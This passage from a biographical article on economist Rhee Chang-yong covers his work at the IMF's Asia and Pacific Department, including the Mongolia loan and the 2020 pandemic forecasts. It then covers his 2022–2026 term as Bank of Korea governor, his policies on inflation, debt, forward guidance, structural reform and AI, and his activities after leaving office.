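The advice relies on a distinction between unequal opportunity, which the state should correct, and unequal outcomes that reflect effort, which it can tolerate. The obvious criticism is that parents' outcomes become their children's opportunities. Household spending accounted for 55 to 96 percent of the inequality in access to secondary school in the six countries for which the chapter calculated its share. Zhuang and colleagues accepted that parents' incomes affect children's opportunities, and replied that governments should guarantee children equal access to public services. That would help with schools and clinics, but rich parents could still buy private tuition or pass on property.

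In *Income and Wealth Inequality in Asia and the Pacific*, Zhuang (2023) later added financialisation (the growing role of finance in the economy) and, for some countries, population ageing to the list of causes.

### Director of the Asia and Pacific Department

Christine Lagarde, then managing director of the IMF, named Rhee director of its Asia and Pacific Department in November 2013. He took over from Anoop Singh on 10 February 2014, according to the IMF (2013), and became the first South Korean in the institution's senior leadership.

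The department reviews the region's economies, usually every year, under Article IV of the IMF's founding agreement. It also publishes forecasts and runs lending programmes. For each review, a staff team holds talks with the government and writes a report, which the Executive Board then discusses, as in *Republic of Korea 2022 Article IV Consultation* (2022). The board represents the member countries, and its conclusions can differ from the staff's.

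The regional forecasts are published with research on longer-term questions. In the *Regional Economic Outlook for Asia and Pacific, October 2021* (2021), for example, the staff estimated that a major effort to reduce non-tariff trade barriers would raise GDP by about 1.6 percent after five years. They advised governments to pair such reforms with help for people who might lose from them, much as the ADB study had recommended.

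Rhee supervised these publications, but other economists did most of the writing. One outlook from the pandemic, *Regional Economic Outlook* by Banerji, Deb and colleagues, lists six main authors and two team leaders, who worked "under the overall direction" of Rhee and Ostry, the economist whose research the ADB study had cited. Rhee's own views are easier to find in his briefings, blog posts and interviews.

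### The loan to Mongolia

Mongolia borrowed from the IMF in 2017 after a slump in commodity prices. Minerals had made up 90 percent of its exports, and the loss of revenue pushed the budget deficit to 20 percent of GDP, according to Public Finance Focus's *IMF approves $5.5bn loan package to rebuild Mongolian economy* (2017). In its yearly review, the IMF (2017) concluded that loose budget and monetary policies had also worsened the country's existing weaknesses.

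On 24 May 2017 the IMF's Executive Board approved a three-year loan to Mongolia of 434.3 million dollars. This was 435 percent of Mongolia's quota, the subscription that each member pays to the IMF and that helps determine how much it can borrow. Mongolia received only 38.6 million dollars immediately, according to *IMF Executive Board Approves Financial Arrangement for Mongolia* (2017). The loan made up about 8 percent of a rescue of about 5.5 billion dollars, in which the ADB, the World Bank, Japan, South Korea and China's central bank also took part.

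In return, the Mongolian government promised to reduce its deficit and debt, rebuild its foreign reserves and repair the banking system. The programme also aimed to protect the poorest citizens with a stronger safety net, according to the IMF's *Key Questions on Mongolia*. In *IMF approves 6th loan facility*, the Dutch research organisation SOMO noted that the conditions included a wage freeze and a rise in personal income tax. It objected that the loan would substantially increase the country's foreign debt, which it put at 26 billion dollars, more than twice GDP. The IMF's share was equal to less than 2 percent of that debt, so the objection applies more strongly to the package as a whole.

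The IMF paid the rest in instalments. Before each payment, a staff team checked Mongolia's progress and agreed on further steps with the government. The board then decided whether to release the money. In October 2017 the staff projected growth of 3.3 percent for the year, the IMF reported in a notice on the first two reviews (2017). The board completed those reviews in December and released another 79.1 million dollars.

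By May 2018 Mongolia had achieved the programme's main goals of reducing the deficit and raising reserves, according to the staff's statement on the fourth review (2018). The staff attributed the recovery to strong foreign demand, so the programme does not fully explain it. An IMF notice republished by the news agency AKIpress described delays to structural reforms and the reversal of three budget measures. These results cover only the first year of a three-year programme. Rhee was responsible for the department's lending throughout, but staff teams conducted the negotiations and the board made the final decisions.

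### The pandemic forecast of April 2020

In mid-April 2020 Rhee announced a forecast of zero growth for Asia that year, which would be its worst result in almost 60 years. He explained the forecast in a blog post, which the World Economic Forum republished as *COVID-19* (2020), and in an online briefing. Lockdowns were closing service businesses directly, and Asia's main customers in the United States and Europe were heading for deep recessions. China had helped the region through the 2009 crisis with a stimulus worth about 8 percent of its GDP, but Rhee did not expect another on that scale.

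The forecast assumed that infections would peak worldwide by mid-year and that recovery would then begin. In the *Transcript of April 2020 Asia and Pacific Department Press Briefing* (2020), Rhee warned that the growth figures "may be too optimistic" if this assumption proved wrong.

| Economy | Rhee's forecast for 2020 | IMF figure in early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 0% | −1.5% |
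| China | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| India (fiscal year) | 1.9% | −8% |
| South Korea | −1.2% | −1% |

The regional result comes from Furceri, Ostry and Tan's *Divergent Recoveries in Asia* (2021). The figures for China and India are from ICIS's *Developing Asia GDP growth forecast raised after lockdowns eased* (2021), and the South Korean figure is from the IMF (2021).

The forecast for the region was 1.5 percentage points too high, but this figure combines larger errors that partly offset each other. China did better than Rhee had predicted, while India fell short of his forecast by about 10 points. He had supported India's nationwide lockdown as a way to limit the long-term cost of the disease. *Engines Not Yet in Sync* (Ostry 2020) reported that India's output in the second quarter was 24 percent lower than a year earlier.

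At the end of June, Rhee lowered the department's regional forecast to −1.6 percent, according to Xinhua's *IMF revises down forecast for Asian economy* (2020). That figure turned out to be almost exactly right, but in October the department cut it again, to −2.2 percent, which was too pessimistic.

Rhee had better grounds for cautioning against reading the expected rebound as a full recovery. An economy with an output of 100 that grows by 5 percent a year reaches about 110 after two years. If it instead stagnates for a year and then grows by 7 percent, it reaches only 107. By February 2021 Furceri and colleagues expected cumulative losses, measured against pre-pandemic forecasts, to range from almost nothing in China, Japan and Taiwan to more than 20 percentage points in the Philippines.

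A month later Rhee and Katsiaryna Svirydzenka wrote on the IMF's blog that the damage could last. In advanced economies, output had on average still been almost 5 percent below its earlier trend five years after a recession began. They warned that the pandemic had also worsened Asia's older problems, including slow productivity growth, debt, ageing and inequality.

In April 2020, Rhee accepted temporary capital controls as a way for Asian countries to make room for emergency spending. In normal times, he said, countries should be very careful about restricting the movement of capital, because there was little firm evidence that such controls worked. But most Asian countries did not have currencies that foreigners wanted to hold in a crisis, so if they borrowed and spent heavily at home, investors might take their money out and the exchange rate might fall.

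### Advice on South Korea

At the same briefing, a questioner asked whether South Korea needed the cash payments its government was planning. Rhee replied that an American policy was not necessarily right for Asia, since the United States issued the dollar and had more room to spend. He preferred payments to poor and vulnerable people over payments to everyone. He thought the most urgent task was to keep small firms and the self-employed from going bankrupt during a temporary loss of income, because mass unemployment would cost the state far more later.

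Rhee correctly expected South Korea to suffer less than most advanced economies because it had contained COVID-19 without a complete lockdown. However, he was wrong to tell reporters that Koreans had never experienced negative growth, since the economy had shrunk in 1998, during the crisis he had studied with Gormley and Johnson.

By early 2022 Rhee's concern had shifted from emergency support to debt. The Bank of Korea had raised interest rates three times since August 2021, returning them to their pre-pandemic level. In a January interview that KED Global quoted after his nomination, Rhee said that continued growth in national and household debt could seriously affect financial markets. He said South Korea needed to bring its debt ratios under control "through interest rate increases although it is difficult". At a seminar on 26 January he argued against using monetary and fiscal policy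 to boost short-term growth.

These were Rhee's personal comments. The Executive Board, which concluded its review of South Korea on 18 March, praised the government's support for the economy during the pandemic and credited it with limiting lasting damage, according to the IMF (2022). The two positions are compatible, since output had already passed its pre-pandemic level, so the case for further stimulus was weaker.

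Rhee's comments on housing are harder to fit with his advice on debt. In another interview he said the government should not "repeat the mistake" of using taxes and interest rates, which affect the whole economy, to stabilise property prices in particular regions. Yet households borrow largely to buy homes, so a rate rise that slows their borrowing also tends to hold down house prices. His position is consistent if the central bank sets rates with total debt in mind and leaves local housing booms to narrower tools, such as the mortgage lending limits he had praised to foreign investors in 2009.

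## Governor of the Bank of Korea, 2022 to 2026

On 23 March 2022 the outgoing president, Moon Jae-in, nominated Rhee to succeed Lee Ju-yeol as governor. Moon's office said he had discussed the choice with the conservative president-elect, Yoon Suk-yeol. KED Global reported that Yoon's transition committee denied this, although some people speculated that the committee liked the choice.

Lee's term ended on 31 March, before the National Assembly could hold the hearing the law required for his successor. Lawmakers had taken 16 days to approve Lee's first appointment and 19 days to approve his second. The Bank was without a governor for the first time in its history. Senior Deputy Governor Lee Seung-heon ran it, and Joo Sang-yong chaired the Monetary Policy Board, which sets the Base Rate. On 14 April the board raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 1.5 percent.

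According to his Wikipedia entry, Rhee promised at his hearing on 19 April to use the Base Rate against inflation even though this was unpopular, and he defended the plan to privatise the Korea Development Bank. He took office two days later.

### Inflation and household debt

Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy and food prices, and South Korea imports most of its fuel. Under Rhee, the board raised the Base Rate to 3.5 percent by January 2023. The increases in July and October 2022 were half a percentage point each, twice the usual size.

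| Year | Consumer price inflation | Base Rate at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.1% | 3.25% |
| 2023 | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 2024 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Higher rates soon caused trouble in the credit market. Gangwon Province had guaranteed 205 billion won of debt for the developer of a Legoland theme park, and in late September 2022 it said it would put the developer into court receivership. Investors, who had thought such guarantees almost as safe as government debt, began to avoid other property loans and even the bonds of sound companies. In October the government announced a rescue programme of more than 50 trillion won. The Bank accepted a wider range of collateral from banks that needed cash, while continuing to raise the Base Rate.

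Rhee later used this division of labour to explain central bank independence. He told Kearns that the Bank must make hard decisions on inflation on its own, but has to cooperate with the government when lending in an emergency or helping to deal with a failing institution.

In his *Farewell address* of 20 April 2026, Rhee took particular pride in having brought inflation back to about 2 percent "ahead of other major central banks." South Korean inflation fell to 2.0 percent in August 2024, well before American inflation and slightly before that of the euro area, but after British inflation, which had reached 2.0 percent in May. South Korean inflation also had less far to fall, having peaked at 6.3 percent, compared with 9.1 percent in the United States and 11.1 percent in Britain.

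He also said that the ratio of household debt to output had started to decline after rising for over two decades. This ratio can fall while people borrow more, as long as output grows faster than debt, which is roughly what happened in South Korea. Household debt peaked at about 99 percent of GDP in 2021, when the Bank had just begun to raise rates under Lee Ju-yeol, and was close to 90 percent by the end of 2024. Rhee is right that the ratio fell, but the decline began before he became governor.

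Debt and house prices also explain his most disputed decision, to delay cutting interest rates in 2024. By the middle of that year inflation was close to its target and many people wanted lower rates, but the board did not cut them until October. On his last day, Rhee told reporters that rising property prices had threatened financial stability, The Asia Business Daily reported. Before his nomination he had advised using interest rates against debt but not against regional house prices, advice that was hard to follow in practice.

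### Martial law and a weak currency

President Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted it down within hours. Rhee spent the following days answering calls from abroad and assuring foreign officials and investors that South Korea's politics and economy were separate. He later called this the most rewarding moment of his term.

Output still shrank in the first quarter of 2025, and in May the Bank cut its growth forecast for the year from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. In his *Speech* for the Bank's 75th anniversary that June, Rhee blamed American tariffs but said six months of political uncertainty mattered more, because it had delayed the recovery in domestic spending. His reassurance was sound about markets and payments continuing to work, but it would have been wrong as an economic forecast.

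By then the board had cut the Base Rate four times, to 2.5 percent, and it made no further cut in 2025. Rhee warned in the June speech that very low rates would raise house prices in Seoul, which were already rising at about 7 percent a year, more than they would help the wider economy. The won was the other concern. By the end of the year a dollar cost about 1,480 won, more than the average in the crisis year of 1998, even though South Korea had a record current account surplus of 123 billion dollars.

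A trade surplus normally strengthens a currency, because exporters earn more dollars than importers spend. Three days before Rhee left, the Bank's staff published a study of why this had stopped happening, summarised in Financial News' *The last report under Governor Rhee Chang-yong* (2026). Since 2014 South Koreans have owned more abroad than foreigners own in South Korea. Households and companies now buy so many foreign assets, mostly American shares, that they can need more dollars than exporters bring in. Capital outflows weakened the won during 34.9 percent of the period after 2015, up from 21.4 percent of the period before it.

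During these episodes, a surplus larger by one percent of GDP was associated with a real exchange rate that was 0.65 percent weaker, compared with 0.38 percent for Japan and 0.07 percent for the United States. Kim Jihyun, who leads the Bank's international finance research team, said the weak won may enlarge the surplus by making exports cheaper and discouraging spending at home.

In his *New Year Speech* of January 2026, Rhee said an exchange rate in the upper 1,400s of won to the dollar was far out of line with South Korea's economic fundamentals. He singled out the National Pension Service, the state pension fund, because traders knew its plans for investing abroad well enough to bet on a weaker won, and because it kept buying dollars as planned while the authorities were selling them to support the currency. Rhee wanted the fund to hedge more flexibly, and the government had agreed to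 discuss new rules with the fund and the Bank.

His judgement that the won was too weak is hard to reconcile with the staff study. If the demand for foreign shares reflects a lasting change in how South Koreans save, it is one of the fundamentals, and the won may stay weak. Rhee came close to saying this in his farewell address, where he argued that intervention and interest rates could not manage the exchange rate without reforms to pensions, taxes and the labour market. He also regretted the misunderstandings caused by his remarks about small investors in foreign shares.

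### Forward guidance and the K-dot plot

Rhee wanted the public to know where the board thought interest rates were going. Previous governors had given little forward guidance. Under Rhee, the Bank began to report how many of the other six board members were open to a change in the Base Rate within three months. In the second half of 2025, for example, the board held the rate at 2.5 percent and Rhee announced that four of the six were open to a cut to 2.25 percent, according to Central Banking, a trade publication.

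Early in 2026 the Bank extended the horizon to six months and introduced the "K-dot plot", a chart on which each board member places three points to show their interest rate expectations for a single date. On the US Federal Reserve's similar chart, each official marks one expected rate for the end of each year. A Bank of Korea board member who expects the rate to stay at 2.5 percent but sees some chance of a cut can put two points at 2.5 and one at 2.25. The chart therefore shows each member's uncertainty as well as the disagreements between members.

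Investors may mistake such a forecast for a promise. Four members had considered a cut in 2025, but the Bank did not make it because house prices and the exchange rate had become more worrying. Anyone who had bought bonds expecting the cut had reason to complain. Rhee replied that the guidance was conditional, and that the Bank would have to abandon it if people kept judging it as a series of wrong forecasts. In the New Year speech he accepted that guidance could make market rates more volatile for a while, but he thought this was better than leaving investors with a mistaken idea of the Bank's intentions.

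This defence works only if the conditions are clear in advance. If a forecast depends on house prices, investors need to know roughly what rise in prices would rule out a cut. Otherwise the Bank can explain any outcome afterwards. Rhee said foreign observers had praised the system highly, but the six-month version was only a few months old when he left, so there was little evidence of how well it worked.

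### Why should a central bank study schools?

Rhee had promised in his inaugural address to make the Bank the country's leading economic think tank. He told Kearns that some people considered him a "weird governor" because he talked about ageing, education and the labour market. He said he could not set interest rates properly without studying these subjects.

Suppose growth falls to 1 percent. If the economy could sustainably grow at 3 percent, workers and factories are idle, and cheaper credit can put them back to work. If ageing has reduced sustainable growth to 1 percent, little capacity is idle, and cheaper credit will mostly raise prices and debt. The growth figure is the same in both cases, so the central bank has to find out how much of a slowdown is cyclical and how much is structural.

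Rhee estimated that South Korea's potential growth, the rate it can sustain without rising inflation, had fallen from about 4 percent in the mid to late 2000s to below 2 percent in 2025. He thought many South Koreans still regarded 3 or 4 percent as normal. Slower growth also makes contractions more frequent. The Bank's staff estimated that the chance of output shrinking in any given quarter was around 14 percent in 2024, roughly three times what it had been a decade earlier.

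A simple model, which is not the staff's own, shows how this can happen without any increase in volatility. If quarterly growth follows a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of a contraction is

P = Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With potential growth of 3 percent a year, μ is 0.75 percent a quarter. If σ is 0.46, P is about 5 percent. When potential growth falls to 2 percent a year, μ falls to 0.5 and P rises to 14 percent.

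The Bank published more than twenty reports on structural reform during Rhee's term. One of the most controversial, from August 2024, dealt with university admissions. In it, the Bank's researchers traced the low birth rate partly to the crowding of people into Seoul and to competition for places at the best universities. Families move to Seoul for its schools and private tutors, which raises house prices there and makes raising children more expensive. In 2018 Seoul accounted for 16 percent of the country's general high school graduates but 32 percent of those entering Seoul National University.

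The researchers proposed that leading universities admit students roughly in proportion to each region's school-age population. Based on 2018 figures, this would have cut Seoul's share of places at Seoul National University by about half. Families would then have less reason to move to the capital, and talented students elsewhere would have a better chance of admission. Some applicants from Seoul would lose places they would have won under the existing rules. Rhee acknowledged that structural reforms always create winners and losers, and that people judge a proposal by which group they are in.

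Politicians accused the Bank of "overreaching" with its reports on structural reform, and other critics dismissed them as "unnecessary meddling", according to Asia Business Daily's *What Lee Chang-yong Leaves Behind at the Bank of Korea* (2026), a sympathetic column. Rhee replied that the reports were mainly about how to raise potential growth, and that this matters directly for monetary policy. He also cited surveys showing that public trust in the Bank had risen by 18.2 percentage points in the year to February 2025, reaching 66 percent. Among the Bank's staff, 53 percent viewed the discussion of structural reform positively and 9 percent negatively.

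The surveys suggest that the reports did not damage the Bank's reputation, but they do not show whether it should have written them. Rhee's argument is strong support for diagnosing the country's problems, because a governor needs to know how quickly ageing is slowing growth. But he can set the Base Rate without recommending whom a university should admit. Rhee justified the recommendations with the further claim that monetary policy can achieve little in a country that avoids reform. That may well be true, but it would justify central bank advice on almost any subject, and a bank that takes sides in political disputes may find it harder to keep politicians out of its own decisions.

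In his anniversary speech, Rhee observed that Europe had plenty of reform proposals but lacked the political leadership to carry them out. If the same is true of South Korea, more reports will not help much, which is another difficulty for his approach. He partly accepted this, and asked the new government of Lee Jae-myung to choose its priorities and manage the conflicts that would follow.

### Artificial intelligence and Asia's growth

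In a speech in Bangkok on 5 March 2026, Rhee described AI as one of several changes that threatened Asia's way of getting rich (Financial News, *Can Asia Still Succeed?*, 2026). He said that ten years earlier he would have answered yes without hesitation if asked whether Asia's success could continue, but that he was now much more cautious. He said protectionism was dividing world markets, rich countries were rebuilding their own factories, and new technology was reducing the number of jobs that manufacturing could offer.

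For the last point, he drew on a 2019 paper he had written with Jesus Felipe and Aashish Mehta. Manufacturing had at some time provided around 18 percent of jobs in every high-income country, but in today's emerging economies the share has stalled at about 13 percent. Exporting services might be an alternative, but Rhee doubted that Asia could quickly catch up in finance, law or biological research.

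He recommended that governments support new industries, including AI, but stop choosing which companies to back. They should share risks with private lenders and let those lenders select the borrowers, as the FSC had planned to do for small firms in 2008.

At the Bank, Rhee promoted "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country builds and runs with its own data and infrastructure. The Bank and a large South Korean company developed a language model for the Bank's own use. In June 2025 Rhee expected to introduce it later that year, but in January 2026 he promised to unveil it by the end of the month. The Bank also had to change its computer networks, because since 2016 it had kept internal and external systems physically separate for security, which made cloud-based AI difficult to use.

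In *AI and the Korean Economy* (2025), the Bank's staff estimated that AI could raise productivity by 1.1 to 3.2 percent and GDP by 4.2 to 12.6 percent. About half of all jobs were highly exposed to AI. It was likely to make workers in 24 percent of jobs more productive, while those in another 27 percent risked losing work or pay. In October 2025 the staff reported that the number of jobs held by young people had fallen by 211,000 in three years, with 208,000 of the losses in industries highly exposed to AI. The pattern suggests that AI was replacing junior workers, although companies may have cut hiring for other reasons too.

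Rhee himself spoke more often about the risks of depending on the AI boom. The Bank's growth forecast for 2026 was 1.8 percent, but only 1.4 percent without the information technology sector. In January he thought South Korea's chipmakers would do fairly well whichever AI companies won. He was more worried about South Koreans who had bought American AI shares.

After leaving office, he emphasized the danger to the country's industry more. At a conference in Seoul on 27 October 2026, he called the AI boom a stroke of luck for South Korea but warned that falling profits in the industry could bring a correction like the collapse of internet shares in the early 2000s (전, 2026, *이창용 "AI 붐은 한국 경제에 행운⋯산업 편중은 우려"*). The two positions are consistent because a chipmaker that supplies every AI company is protected if one of them fails but not if they all spend less. He also objected to treating AI profits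 as a public good and said that private companies should decide how to invest them.

Four days earlier, his successor, Hyun Song Shin, had been more hopeful, saying that AI investment might be ending the long decline in South Korea's potential growth, according to 이데일리's *신현송 "AI 투자로 韓 잠재성장률 변곡점…연말 추정치 공개"* (2026). Shin promised to publish the Bank's new estimate of potential growth by year-end. A clearly higher figure would weaken Rhee's claim that the country must get used to growth of 2 percent or less.

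### Handover and later work

President Lee Jae-myung nominated Shin on 22 March 2026. Shin had taught at Princeton, Oxford and the London School of Economics before joining the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in 2014. According to Central Banking's *Hyun Song Shin nominated as Bank of Korea governor*, he was well known for warning of excessive borrowing before the 2008 crisis. Rhee had also worked with the BIS, as the first person from a country without a reserve currency to chair its Committee on the Global Financial System.

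The National Assembly approved Shin on 20 April, Rhee's last day, so this time there was no gap between governors. In his inaugural address the next day, Shin praised Rhee for keeping the economy stable and raising the Bank's profile.

Rhee said he would stay in South Korea for the time being and work as an economic commentator and adviser. He had been offered professorships but did not intend to accept any at the time, according to The Korea Times' *Outgoing BOK chief stresses broader role of central bank*. By October he was back at Seoul National University as a specially appointed professor.

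He also became a part-time adviser to Shin for a year from 21 April, at 7 million won a month, as 한 (2026) reported in *한은, 퇴임한 이창용에 매달 700만원…자문 기록은 "관리 안 해"*. Former governors customarily receive such posts, and Lee Ju-yeol was initially paid 10 million won a month. The opposition lawmaker Lee Jong-wook objected that the Bank kept no record of the advice, not even the number of meetings. The Bank answered that most of the advice concerned sensitive matters such as monetary policy.

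Rhee has continued to campaign for structural reform. South Korean law caps the working week at 52 hours. In October 2026, he and researchers at the Bank proposed looser limits for managers and professionals who earn at least 82 million won a year and largely organise their own work, according to the *Herald Business* newspaper. The government was considering exceptions for special economic zones, but Rhee argued in 이데일리's *"주 52시간 예외, 메가특구뿐 아니라 광범위하게 적용해야"* (2026) that they should apply much more widely. He said office workers and production workers work in different ways and need different rules.
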